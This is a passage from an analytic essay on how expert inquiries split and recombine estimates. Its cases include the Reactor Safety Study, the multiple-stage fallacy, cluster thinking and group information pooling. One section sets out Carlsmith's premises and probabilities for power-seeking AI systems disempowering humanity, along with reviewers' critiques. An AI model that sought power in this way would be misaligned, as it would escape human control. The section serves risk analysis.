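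Leaving out fire can be defended when the question is how many weapons will surely destroy a target, because fires depend on the weather and on what there is to burn, and a careful planner should count only damage he can rely on. The Belfer Center's synopsis of *Whole World on Fire* challenges the omission even for that purpose. It says a small group of researchers showed that fire damage from modern weapons often greatly exceeds blast damage, and does so predictably. If the same figures are used to estimate how many people a war would kill, leaving out fire makes the answer too low.

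In a hostile review of *Whole World on Fire*, *Physics Today*'s reviewer objected that newcomers had "discovered" something specialists had long known, and that Eden and her collaborator Theodore Postol had only a conspiracy theory to support the claim that planners deliberately ignored fire. If specialists did know, the case is a clearer example of a lost consideration, because their knowledge didn't reach the plans. The charge of conspiracy doesn't fit Eden's explanation, which requires only that capable people keep to their routines. The objection about the predictability of fire damage is more serious, since it affects whether planners could have produced useful figures much earlier.

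They came close to including fire in the early 1990s but did not. The specialisation that led them to neglect it had also let them predict blast very well.

### Breaking a reactor into components

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, also called WASH-1400, was a more deliberate attempt at decomposed inquiry. The US government wanted to know how likely a nuclear power station was to have a serious accident. No commercial reactor of the usual type had suffered a meltdown, so there were no past cases to count. But engineers had records of how often valves, pumps and switches failed. A team led by Norman Rasmussen estimated the chance that each component would fail and combined these chances into an overall risk.

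The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* reports that Stephen Hanauer of the Atomic Energy Commission asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been very inconsistent.

Rasmussen's team combined fault trees, like the one for the car that won't start, with event trees. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and traces what could follow. In a fault tree, the branches meet at "and" gates, where every cause must occur, or "or" gates, where one is enough. If two independent pumps each have a one in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 10,000, and the chance that at least one fails is about one in 50.

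In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked seven experts, including past critics and defenders of the Reactor Safety Study, to review it. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) judged the study's method sound but found serious faults in how the team had applied it.

One concern was whether the analysis was complete. A reactor has perhaps billions of possible accident sequences, and the team had kept only a small number that it considered important. The experiments on pruned fault trees suggest that people who see only such a selection will pay too little attention to what was left out. The reviewers accepted that no list could be complete and asked whether the missing sequences might at least double the overall risk. Nobody had found such a sequence in the three years since publication. Some reviewers still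 had "a nagging uncertainty", and one, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than the upper limit set by experience. The review therefore showed that a serious omission was possible but didn't identify one.

### Failures with the same cause

The reviewers had better evidence of a missed interaction. Nuclear engineers install several safety systems so that one can take over if another fails. If an accident requires three independent failures, each with a one in 100 chance, its probability is one in a million. If there is also a one in 10,000 chance of a fire that disables all three systems, the probability rises to about 101 in a million, even though each of the three original estimates was correct.

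Something like this happened at the Browns Ferry power station in Alabama in March 1975, seven months before the final study appeared. A fire disabled systems that were supposed to back each other up, and breaches of the rules on separating cables made the damage worse. Seven of the reactor's 11 relief valves failed early, and the last four failed after five and a half hours. This left only one source of water, a pump designed for another purpose and too small for the long term. Workers repaired the valves in time and shut the reactor down safely.

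Rasmussen's team hadn't identified fire as an important cause of accidents. It knew that several failures could share a cause, and it devoted about 30 pages in two volumes to the problem. But it looked for shared causes only in event trees that it had already selected for other reasons. If an analyst assumes that six failures are independent and each has a one in 100 chance, the probability of all six is one in a trillion. The analyst may discard that sequence before anybody asks whether one fire could cause all six failures.

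When the team did allow for shared causes, the result could depend on an arbitrary choice of formula. Each control rod, which helps to stop the nuclear reaction, had about a one in 10,000 chance of failing. The team wanted the chance that three neighbouring rods would fail together. If they fail independently, it is 10⁻¹². If one per cent of single failures involve all the rods, it is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

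√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹

An ordinary average gives about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times the team's figure. The reviewers saw no good reason for the team's choice and wrote that its arbitrariness "boggles the mind". The team used the same method for earthquakes, where it also forgot to allow for the number of pairs of safety systems that could fail together.

The analysis of Browns Ferry also separated calculation from engineering. The last four valves failed because frequent use had exhausted their compressed air, but the team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63 per cent chance that they would have failed sooner. The reviewers compared this to treating a car's range as random. If a car travels 250 miles on one tank of petrol, the same formula gives it about a 15 per cent chance of travelling 500 on the next.

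### What reached the summary

Rasmussen's team was the first to systematically calculate the delayed effects of reactor accidents, including cancers, genetic defects and contaminated land, but the study's executive summary left these out when it compared nuclear accidents with car crashes and other hazards, counting only early deaths. Several readers of the draft asked the team to at least label the figures "early fatalities", but it didn't. The number of delayed cancers was also very uncertain. If radiation multiplies a person's existing risk of cancer for life, instead of adding a fixed amount for a limited period, the true number could be about four times the team's estimate.

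The team understated its uncertainty in other ways too. It studied two reactors in detail and extended the results to 98 others without allowing for all the differences between them. It claimed that its overall probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five. The reviewers thought this range too narrow, but couldn't tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The team had probably underrated operators' ability to improvise, as those at Browns Ferry did. Harold Lewis, who chaired the review, repeated this in an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which presents the electricity industry's view, concludes that the estimates are most likely too pessimistic and at worst too optimistic by a factor of less than four.

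These faults were hard to find because the report was nearly a foot thick, had many authors and lacked an index. Reviewers had to go from one appendix to another to follow a calculation. Outside critics, including the Union of Concerned Scientists in *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), had raised many of the problems before the official review. In its *NRC Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (1979), issued after the review, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary. WISE, an anti-nuclear campaign group, quotes the Commission as saying that it also did not regard the overall risk figure as reliable.

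The study was more successful at ranking dangers. Rasmussen's team found that small coolant leaks, disturbances to normal operation and human error contributed heavily to the overall risk. Lewis and colleagues agreed, and complained that the Commission hadn't adjusted its research and regulation accordingly. Six months later, the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. After a disturbance, a relief valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and operators who misunderstood the situation reduced the emergency cooling. An inquiry can therefore give useful advice about where to look for danger even if its estimate of the overall probability is unreliable.

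### The inquiries nobody remembers

People study these cases because something went wrong, so the cases can show how experts neglect a consideration, but not how often they do. Lewis and colleagues use the card game bridge to explain why a striking event can mislead. All of the roughly 635 billion possible hands are equally likely, but a player who receives 13 spades may get into the newspapers. Someone who knew bridge only from newspapers would therefore have the wrong idea of what a normal hand looks like.

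Three cases of failure are almost useless for judging whether 2 per cent or half of large inquiries fail. If there had been 200 inquiries, each with a 2 per cent chance of failing in a way that became famous, there would be about a three in four chance of at least three famous failures. If half the inquiries had failed, three cases would also be easy to find.

Selection also affects which kinds of failure appear. In each case, somebody eventually recognised what the experts had neglected, because a consideration that nobody ever thinks of can't become a case study. Collections like this will therefore contain few pure omissions even if omissions are common.

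A better estimate would require choosing a sample of inquiries before knowing how they turned out, then checking each for neglected considerations. O'Reilly and colleagues wanted many more cases before deciding whether a wide range or no estimate serves policymakers better. Comparisons within one inquiry can also help. The IPCC's two working groups had access to much the same evidence about ice sheets but made different decisions, so we can learn more about the effect of procedure by comparing those decisions than by studying either alone.

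Successes are especially easy to overlook because nobody can identify an accident that was prevented. Rasmussen's team found that, in one of the two reactors it studied, the largest contributor to the risk of a meltdown was a problem with a check valve, which is supposed to let water flow in only one direction. By the time of the review, engineers had dealt with the problem in the affected reactors.

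## How separate estimates are combined into one verdict

In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because a piece of Lockheed Martin's software produced output in imperial units and the NASA software that received it treated it as metric. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives this as an example of what can go wrong when different groups do different steps of a calculation.

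A mismatch of units is easy to correct once someone notices it. But even when the units match and every consideration is included, the method of combining the estimates can enlarge their errors or reverse the verdict.

### When errors cancel and when they pile up

Many estimates about the future are products of other estimates. The expected death toll of an accident, for example, is the chance of the accident times the number of people nearby times the share of them it would kill. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that if two parts of a product are each 20 per cent too high, the product is 44 per cent too high, since 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44. If one part is too high and the other too low, the errors partly cancel.

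For larger errors it is convenient to count in powers of ten. An estimate ten times too high has an error of 1, and an estimate ten times too low has an error of −1. The error of a product is then the sum of the errors of its parts. The typical size of an error is its standard deviation, and the square of that is its variance. For three parts with errors e₁, e₂ and e₃,

Var(total) = Var(e₁) + Var(e₂) + Var(e₃) + 2[Cov(e₁, e₂) + Cov(e₁, e₃) + Cov(e₂, e₃)]

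The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction. It equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

Suppose a forecaster who judges a whole quantity at once makes errors with a standard deviation of 1.5 powers of ten, so she is typically wrong by a factor of about 30. She could instead split the quantity into three parts and estimate each with a standard deviation of 0.5, or a factor of about three. If the three errors are independent, the total variance is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.87, or a factor of about seven. But if each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.8, each covariance is 0.2 and the total variance is 0.75 + 1.2 = 1.95. The standard deviation is then about 1.4, or a factor of about 25, so splitting the quantity improves her accuracy very little.

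Three specialists who have all read the same optimistic report are likely to make correlated errors, even if they never speak to each other. For decomposition to help, the parts also have to be easier to estimate than the whole. If each of the three parts had a standard deviation of 0.9, the total would have a standard deviation of 1.56 even with independent errors, and the forecaster would do better to estimate the whole directly.

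Correlation has the opposite effect when the last step is a subtraction. Suppose an inquiry estimates a project's benefits at 100 and its harms at 80, each with a standard deviation of 20. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is about a 24 per cent chance that the harms actually exceed the benefits. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both teams misjudged how powerful the technology would be, the chance falls to about 6 per cent. Whoever combines the estimates therefore needs to know how they were produced and what calculation they will be used in.

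### When splitting an estimate makes it better

MacGregor and Armstrong tested this with 280 people recruited through a student newspaper in Oregon, using ten quantities with known values. Some people estimated a quantity directly. Others estimated components that the researchers had chosen and that combined to give the answer. The researchers scored each answer by how many times too high or too low it was, so a perfect answer scored 1.

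| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Direct estimates | Split estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina in a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in a year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
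| Pairs of athletic shoes made in a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents in a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made in a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide in a year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting helped with five of the six large numbers, though the improvement was statistically clear for only three. It made the answers worse for three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the gain for large numbers as roughly twentyfold, but they got this figure by subtracting one score from the other. Dividing the scores gives a typical improvement of three or four times.

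They expected this pattern because people have little feel for very large numbers. In an earlier paper, Armstrong and his colleagues had accidentally printed that a Philadelphia radio station received 66.5 billion cards from listeners, about 16 for every person then alive. The true figure was 66.5 million, but other writers repeated the misprint without questioning it.

Splitting a question into components can make estimates worse, as it did for the question about Argentine immigrants. People were as uncertain about each component as about the answer itself, and their errors weren't independent. The middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of ten when people answered directly, but a factor of about 140 when their estimates of the components were combined.

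Splitting a question into parts did little to reduce people's overconfidence. Those who answered directly expected 39 per cent of their estimates to fall within 10 per cent of the truth, but only 11 per cent did. Those who split the question expected 33 per cent to fall within that range, but only 9 per cent did.

Quantities in long-term questions are often enormous and very uncertain, which favours splitting them. But we can't look up the parts as we can the population of the United States, and some parts, such as the chance that a civilisation recovers from a collapse, may be as hard to estimate as the whole. The participants also received a ready-made split, so the experiment didn't test how well people can devise their own, as they would have to when studying the far future.

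### Chains of steps

Forecasters often describe a future event as a chain in which A must happen, then B, then C. The probability of the whole chain is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

where the upright bar means "given". The equation is always true, but people often put the wrong numbers into it. Suppose each of five stages, considered separately, has a 60 per cent chance. Multiplying these figures gives 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. But if each later stage has an 85 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the right answer is 0.6 × 0.85⁴, or about 0.31.

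A gap like this appears whenever the stages share a cause. For example, suppose a candidate must pass five tests. There is a 40 per cent chance that he is strong, with a 95 per cent chance of passing each test, and a 60 per cent chance that he is weak, with about a 37 per cent chance of passing each. His chance of passing any single test is 60 per cent, but his chance of passing all five is 31 per cent. Each pass is evidence that he is strong, so after he passes four, his chance of passing the fifth is 93 per cent.

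Before the 2016 American primaries, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. Eliezer Yudkowsky criticised this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. With four stages behind Trump and two to go, Silver's reasoning implied a 25 per cent chance, whereas prediction markets gave him 74 per cent. The market price is better evidence against the original estimate than Trump's victory, because it suggests how much his early successes had changed people's expectations about the remaining stages. The victory alone would be weak evidence, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen.

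Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. According to *multiple stage fallacy*, a summary of the idea, one can make almost anything look improbable, including things that have happened, by listing enough stages.

In a decomposed inquiry, a specialist who receives only the fourth stage may not know what to assume about the first three, and so can easily estimate the wrong probability. A treaty banning certain weapons, for example, could be more or less likely if two countries have already built them. There is no standard correction, because earlier stages can also make later ones less likely, as when a small disaster frightens governments into preventing a large one.

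The number of stages can distort the answer even when everyone's assumptions are correct. A cautious expert may be unwilling to go above 90 per cent for any step. If a process needs ten steps to succeed and each has a 99 per cent chance, the whole process has about a 90 per cent chance, but the expert's figures give only 35 per cent. The EA Forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite effect. When an event could happen by many routes, small overestimates for each route add up to a large one. If ten independent routes each have a 1 per cent chance and an expert gives each 5 per cent, the total rises from about 10 per cent to 40 per cent.

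People who judge a chain as a whole make a different mistake. They forget to multiply the probabilities. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of opening each of ten unrelated locks has only about a 35 per cent chance of opening them all, which is lower than most people would guess. *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (2016) suggests that Yudkowsky's point may help to explain this error. If success at one stage usually predicts success at the next in everyday life, people may be applying a habit that works well there. Yudkowsky ends his post by advising people never to reason in stages. That seems too strong, because some events do require many things to happen, and a forecaster who doesn't list them may forget to allow for them.

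### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to combine estimates in this way for a long-term question is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would take power from humanity by 2070 and thereby cause an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He gave each premise in his argument a probability, assuming the earlier premises were true.

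| Premise | Probability in 2021 |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
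| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The probabilities Carlsmith assigned to his premises multiply to about 5 per cent. In May 2022, he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. He could have doubled the original estimate with small changes, such as raising the probabilities of the first five premises to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46 per cent.

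He warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. When he used low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also discussed the multiple-stage fallacy and tried a version with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gave about 5 per cent. This is a weak check, since he deliberately kept his numbers consistent between versions. His better reply to Yudkowsky was that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen.

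Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked a group of outside readers to review his report. One kept all six premises and arrived at 3.5 per cent, while another used three and arrived at more than 77 per cent. The second objected that Carlsmith had the chain backwards, because survival is the outcome that requires many things to go right.

If, for example, safety depended on five successes, each with an 80 per cent chance given the earlier ones, humanity would have a 33 per cent chance of being safe and the risk would be 67 per cent. Someone who accepted both this list and Carlsmith's would be contradicting himself and would have to change some of the numbers, though he couldn't work out which from the arithmetic alone. Carlsmith did restate his argument in terms of survival, but humanity is still safe in that version if any one of the six premises fails, so the restatement doesn't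 answer the objection.

A third reviewer thought it better to ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely than to ask how it could avoid catastrophe. A world that avoids catastrophe until 2070 only by luck would count as a success on Carlsmith's list, even if the danger were about to return.

Later writers have divided the same argument differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), for example, treats an AI system's awareness of its own situation as a separate precondition, and its claims don't correspond exactly to Carlsmith's premises. A reader therefore can't take a probability from one list and use it in the other.

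David Thorstad, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that the case depends on a strong form of the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power. He examines the leading defences and concludes that none establishes a strong enough form. Several premises share this assumption, so if he is right, a forecaster should probably lower the probabilities of the third, fourth and fifth premises together. Three specialists who each estimated one of these premises would all make the same mistake, so their agreement would not show that they were right.

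### Allowing for a flawed argument

All these calculations take for granted that the argument behind them is sound. Ord and colleagues show how to drop that assumption. Let X be a catastrophe and A the claim that a report's argument is sound. The report gives P(X | A), but someone deciding what to do needs

P(X) = P(X | A)P(A) + P(X | not A)P(not A)

Suppose the report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so there is only a one in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and even then the chance of catastrophe is only one in 1,000. The risk is then

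(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so a more precise calculation within the same argument would be useless.

One in 1,000 is a low estimate of the chance that the report has a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on calculating them correctly.

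Their main example is the safety case for a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Physicists had argued, in about 30 steps, that the annual risk of the collider producing a form of matter that would destroy the Earth was below two in a billion. Even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 per cent chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had run for five years, two researchers found a flaw. The argument relied partly on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but any observers would have to be on a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was lower, at under one in a trillion a year, which would make the original conclusion true despite the flaw.

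The correction matters most for extreme claims. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the chance of a black-hole disaster at a larger collider near Geneva below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there were a one in a billion chance that his argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the risk would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times his limit. The same correction would hardly change a claimed risk of 10 per cent.

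P(X | not A), the probability of disaster if the report's argument is flawed, is hard to estimate. If that probability is also one in a billion, the correction changes nothing. Ord and colleagues admit that we usually have very little idea what the number should be. Some theorists would give a range, which leads to imprecise expected values. A critic who can choose the number freely can also make any activity look dangerous. Ord and colleagues reply that when an act has no plausible way to cause disaster, such as dropping a pencil, refraining is just as likely to cause one, so the two risks cancel.

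They advise looking for independent arguments. If a second argument also has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, both arguments fail only once in a million times. The extra risk then falls from one in a million to one in a billion. But if one flaw in ten affects both arguments, the extra risk falls only to one in 10 million. A second team that borrows the first team's data or assumptions may add much less safety than it seems to.

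The same correction can reverse a verdict about expected value. Suppose a project is worth +40 if a long argument for it is sound and −100 if it isn't, and the argument has a 70 per cent chance of being sound. The expected value is 28 − 30 = −2, so the project should not go ahead, even though the argument for it is probably sound.

### One long calculation or several rough views

A chain of premises has no obvious place for doubts that don't belong to any premise. Carlsmith had two such doubts about his conclusion: detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He tried to allow for both, but only "hazily".

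In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, contrasted two ways of combining separate estimates into a decision. In sequence thinking, a person builds one model of the decision, makes a best guess about each question in it, and accepts whatever follows. In cluster thinking, she considers the decision from several perspectives, such as expert opinion, the record of similar projects and an explicit calculation. She notes which choice each one supports and gives more weight to the perspectives she considers robust, meaning that their conclusions would probably not change with more information and thought.

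His example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. The sequence thinker estimates lives saved per dollar for both. She cuts the first estimate by 50 per cent twice, for optimistic evidence and doubts about the organisation. She cuts the second by 95, 75, 80 and 95 per cent in turn, for speculation, doubts about the organisation, expert opinion and the poor record of such charities. This leaves the first estimate at a quarter of its original size and the second at 1/8,000. But space colonisation still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the one for vaccination. A cluster thinker would count the calculation as one uncertain point in favour of space colonisation and choose vaccination, which has more reliable points in its favour.

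The difference is how much one uncertain number can affect the verdict. Karnofsky says that cluster thinkers "sandbox" uncertain perspectives, meaning that they limit each perspective's influence however extreme its conclusion is. A shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times as important as another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as important.

This protects against a missing or badly estimated number, the error Karnofsky thinks sequence thinkers are most prone to. The economist Robin Hanson listed ten conditions for cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) to be worth buying, and gave each a probability of 50 to 80 per cent. If one of those probabilities should have been one in 100,000, the result is too high by a factor of at least 50,000. Karnofsky also imagines a drunk man who has concluded that he should jump from a height.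 The man needs a rule that stops him from acting on strange conclusions, because he would use the same impaired judgement to adjust his numbers.

But a rule like that can also block a crucial consideration. In the earlier expected-value example, the discovery that an accident would be irreversible reversed the verdict. That discovery would probably be new, uncertain and extreme, so a cluster thinker might limit its weight and go on supporting the technology. Cluster thinkers are also unlikely to change their minds at every rung of Bostrom's ladder, which protects them from unreliable considerations but makes them likely to give a correct one too little weight.

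The perspectives may also share their errors. Expert opinion, common sense and the record of similar projects can look like three independent reasons against an unusual idea when all three reflect the same past experience, which doesn't cover the next thousand years.

Karnofsky sees uses for both sequence thinking and cluster thinking. GiveWell used explicit calculations to explore a subject, because they reveal assumptions that other people can criticise and sometimes lead to unconventional ideas, but it relied more on cluster thinking for the final choice. He thought the world needed more sequence thinking, even though he trusted it less for decisions. His evidence for preferring cluster thinking in decisions is mostly analogy. Successful forecasting systems, for example, tend to combine several models, but forecasters can check those models against election results and prices.

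### Scoring the parts before judging the whole

In 1956 Daniel Kahneman, then a psychologist in the Israeli army, noticed that interviewers' overall impressions of recruits poorly predicted how the recruits would do. He had the interviewers score six traits separately, including sociability and punctuality. A simple average of the scores predicted performance better than the old impressions. The interviewers' intuitive judgements were also useful if they made them after scoring the traits, and combining these judgements with the average gave the best predictions.

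Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony turned this into a method for business decisions in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (MIT Sloan Management Review). Their mediating assessments protocol has three steps, which they illustrate with a board considering whether to buy another company.

1. Before studying the case, the board chooses a handful of topics that will matter, such as cost savings and the quality of the other company's managers.
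2. A team studies each topic and rates how strongly the evidence on it favours the purchase, ignoring the other topics and how important this one is. Board members then review each rating, first individually and then together.
3. Only when all the ratings are on display does the board discuss the purchase as a whole and vote.

"One of the essential purposes of MAP is basically to delay intuition," Kahneman told The Washington Post. People form an impression quickly, interpret later facts to fit it and change it slowly. In an ordinary acquisition, enthusiasm grows as the deal approaches, and a serious problem can end up in an appendix. Fixing the list of topics in advance makes such a problem harder to overlook.

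Unlike the CIA's car purchase, the method has no fixed weights. Kahneman and his co-authors advise against them partly because executives reject formulas that leave no room for interactions between the criteria. Instead, the method has experienced people make a holistic judgement after they have seen all the ratings. The board should examine any make-or-break topic first, such as whether a new technology works at all.

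There is little evidence for the full protocol. Many studies have found that structured interviews predict performance better than unstructured ones, but those interviews assess a few familiar traits, and employers can soon check their predictions against the candidate's work. A venture capital firm that adopted the protocol told Kahneman and his colleagues that it saved time and had improved several investments. The MIT Sloan Management Review article adds that measuring the effects will take years.

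On a long-term question, the protocol would protect against hasty impressions and some kinds of loss, but it could make omissions and missed interactions more likely. A panel that chooses its topics before studying the case may have no place for a consideration that emerges later. Ratings can also conceal what matters, as when the gain from reusing nuclear fuel reached Ana as a "modest benefit". If the panel settles each rating by vote, the majority ratings can be inconsistent with each other.

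Keeping the topics separate can also prevent an expert from rating her own evidence. The engineer in the nanotechnology example knew how long each project would take, but whether that favoured waiting depended on what would prompt people to prepare. Under the protocol, she would have to rate how strongly her figures favour starting now. She can't even decide whether the rating should be positive or negative without an answer from the sociologist's chapter, which she is required to ignore. She could give a rating for each possible answer and let the panel choose between them at the end, but only if she already suspects that her rating depends on his answer.

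## Whether lone thinkers or teams are better at bringing considerations together

The main attraction of giving a whole question to one person is that she can see how facts from different fields affect each other. An engineer who also knew how societies respond to warnings could see that her figures depend on what prompts people to prepare. Nobody would have to guess which facts she needed, and no summary could leave them out. But one person can think about only a few things at once and can't become an expert on everything a long-term question involves.

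### Connecting facts a few at a time

*Getting the Picture* (Akerlof, Holden and Li, 2026) models people who may have every fact a decision needs and still not reach the conclusion, because they can hold only a few facts in working memory at once. Economists usually assume instead that people can immediately work out what follows from the facts they have.

In one example, Mr Stitch is choosing between two suits. The first scores 10 for fabric and 3 for fit, the second scores 2 and 8, and he cares equally about both qualities. If he can hold four numbers in mind, he sees at once that the first suit wins by 13 to 10. If he can hold only two, he needs three steps. He compares the fabrics and remembers a difference of +8, compares the fits and remembers −5, then adds the two differences. If he can hold only one number, he can never choose, because connecting facts requires holding at least two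 in mind.

A lone thinker therefore also has to split a large question, but she knows what she will use each intermediate result for. However, she can store a result only if she has a concept for it. Akerlof and colleagues illustrate this with Ms Lodge, who will rent a house if it is in the city near cafés or in the suburbs with a garden. Whether the garden matters depends on where the house is, so she can't score the attributes separately. She can think about only two facts at a time, but if she has the concepts of a "good city house" and a "good suburban house", she can check each with two facts and then combine the results.

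With enough concepts of this kind, even a person with a very small working memory can handle interactions. Ana, who was deciding what to do with nuclear waste, might have avoided her mistake if she had thought of the repository as a mine that somebody may want to open.

People acquire such concepts through experience. Akerlof and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment in which chess players looked at a board for five seconds and tried to reconstruct it. When the position came from a real game, experts placed about 16 of 20 pieces correctly and novices about four. When the pieces were arranged randomly, both placed about three. Experts had learnt to remember familiar arrangements as single units. Nobody has watched a far future unfold, so even a brilliant generalist may have few such units to think with.

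People who can't complete a chain of reasoning often jump to a conclusion. Mr Stitch might notice how much better the first fabric is and decide without considering the fit. A voter with mixed evidence about a politician can end up thinking him good or bad, depending on which evidence the voter considers first. Similarly, someone on a deliberation ladder who starts with the medical benefits of nanotechnology might reach a different verdict from someone who starts with the weapons, even if both have the same facts. The model shows how this can happen but doesn't estimate how often.

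### Relying on other people's evidence

Most of the facts that bear on a large question come from other people's work. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that this is unavoidable, because "intellect is too small and life too short". He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team spent about 50 person-years on equipment and another 50 collecting data. One group then spent about 60 person-years analysing a third of the data. At that rate, the whole project would have taken a single physicist about 280 years, and one team member expected a better technique to supersede the result within three years.

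According to Hardwig, a person can have good reason to believe something without any evidence for it, if she has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. She usually can't check that person's reasoning without the same training. She can ask other experts whom to trust, but then she relies on them instead. Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts, even when her own objection still seems good to her.

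Experts rely on each other in the same way. Suppose Alice knows *m* and Ben knows *n*. Carol trusts Alice and knows that *m* implies *o*. Dan trusts Ben and Carol and knows that *n* and *o* together imply *p*. Dan can conclude that *p* is true, but nobody has all the evidence for it. Hardwig thinks we must accept either that people can know things without having the evidence or that only the community knows *p*.

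Such a chain can fail as Ana's inquiry did, if something Alice learnt while establishing *m* casts doubt on Dan's last step.

Hardwig's case for deference also depends on the claim that long study makes experts less likely to be wrong. This is plausible for particle physics, but less so for judgements about the next thousand years, because no expert gets feedback on them. He also accepts that when the best experts disagree, a layperson must either suspend belief or choose on non-rational grounds. Anyone combining expert reports on a long-term question will often be in this position.

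Elijah Millgram extends the problem to experts in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015). Each specialism has its own standards for a good argument, which outsiders haven't learnt, so specialists are laypeople in each other's fields. Enlightenment thinkers urged everyone to think for themselves, but the later growth of specialised knowledge made this impossible. If Millgram is right, someone who writes one chapter of an inquiry can't tell whether another chapter is sound.

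That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because outsiders can spot some errors. The strange average in the Reactor Safety Study, for example, would have puzzled any reader with mathematical training. But an outsider is much less likely to notice that a specialist has relied on a discredited data set or left out a standard control.

Dellsén argues in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* that experts should weigh the evidence for themselves, partly because agreement is stronger evidence when people reach it separately. If two of three glaciologists simply trust the third, a reader has one check on the result instead of three. So although the person who combines the reports has to rely on specialists, she should want those in the same field to rely less on each other.

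### Facts that nobody mentions

Teams can bring more knowledge to a question than any one member has, but only if the members share what they know. Li and colleagues based their evacuation task for language models on an experiment in Stasser and Titus's *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). Stasser and Titus illustrate the problem with an example in which seven equally strong reasons for option A and four for option B are divided among three people.

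| | Reasons for A | Reasons for B |
|---|---|---|
| **First member knows** | a₁, a₂, a₃ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| **Second member knows** | a₁, a₄, a₅ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| **Third member knows** | a₁, a₆, a₇ | b₁, b₂, b₃, b₄ |
| **The group knows** | all seven | all four |

Each member prefers B by four reasons to three, although the group's information favours A by seven to four.

In Stasser and Titus's experiment, students in groups of four chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student president. One candidate had eight good points and each of the others had four. When every student read everything, 83 per cent of 18 groups chose the best candidate. In 38 other groups, each student read only two of the best candidate's eight good points but all his bad ones. These students could have recovered the missing information by talking, and had been warned that others might know different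 things, but only 18 per cent of their groups chose him.

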